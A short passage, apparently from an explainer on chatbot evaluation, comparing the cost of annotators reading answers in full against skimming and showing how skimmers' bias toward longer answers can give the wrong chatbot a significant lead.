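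Accurate votes cost more when the answers are long. Reading two 500-word answers in full takes about 250 seconds, which costs $1.46 at $21 an hour. If annotators could only reduce their error rate from 26% to 10% by reading both answers in full, the 1,224 votes would cost about $1,785 and take 85 hours. On these figures, the researcher would save money by letting annotators skim and buying more votes.

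That saving depends on the skimmers' errors being random. If skimmers favor longer answers, as in the earlier example where they missed 30% of the wins of the chatbot with shorter answers and 21% of its opponent's, the 3,404 votes would produce a statistically significant lead for the wrong chatbot about two thirds of the time. Even if careful readers never made mistakes, the researcher would need them to read about 740 comparisons in full to detect that imbalance reliably. This would cost roughly $1,080, about as much as the study itself.
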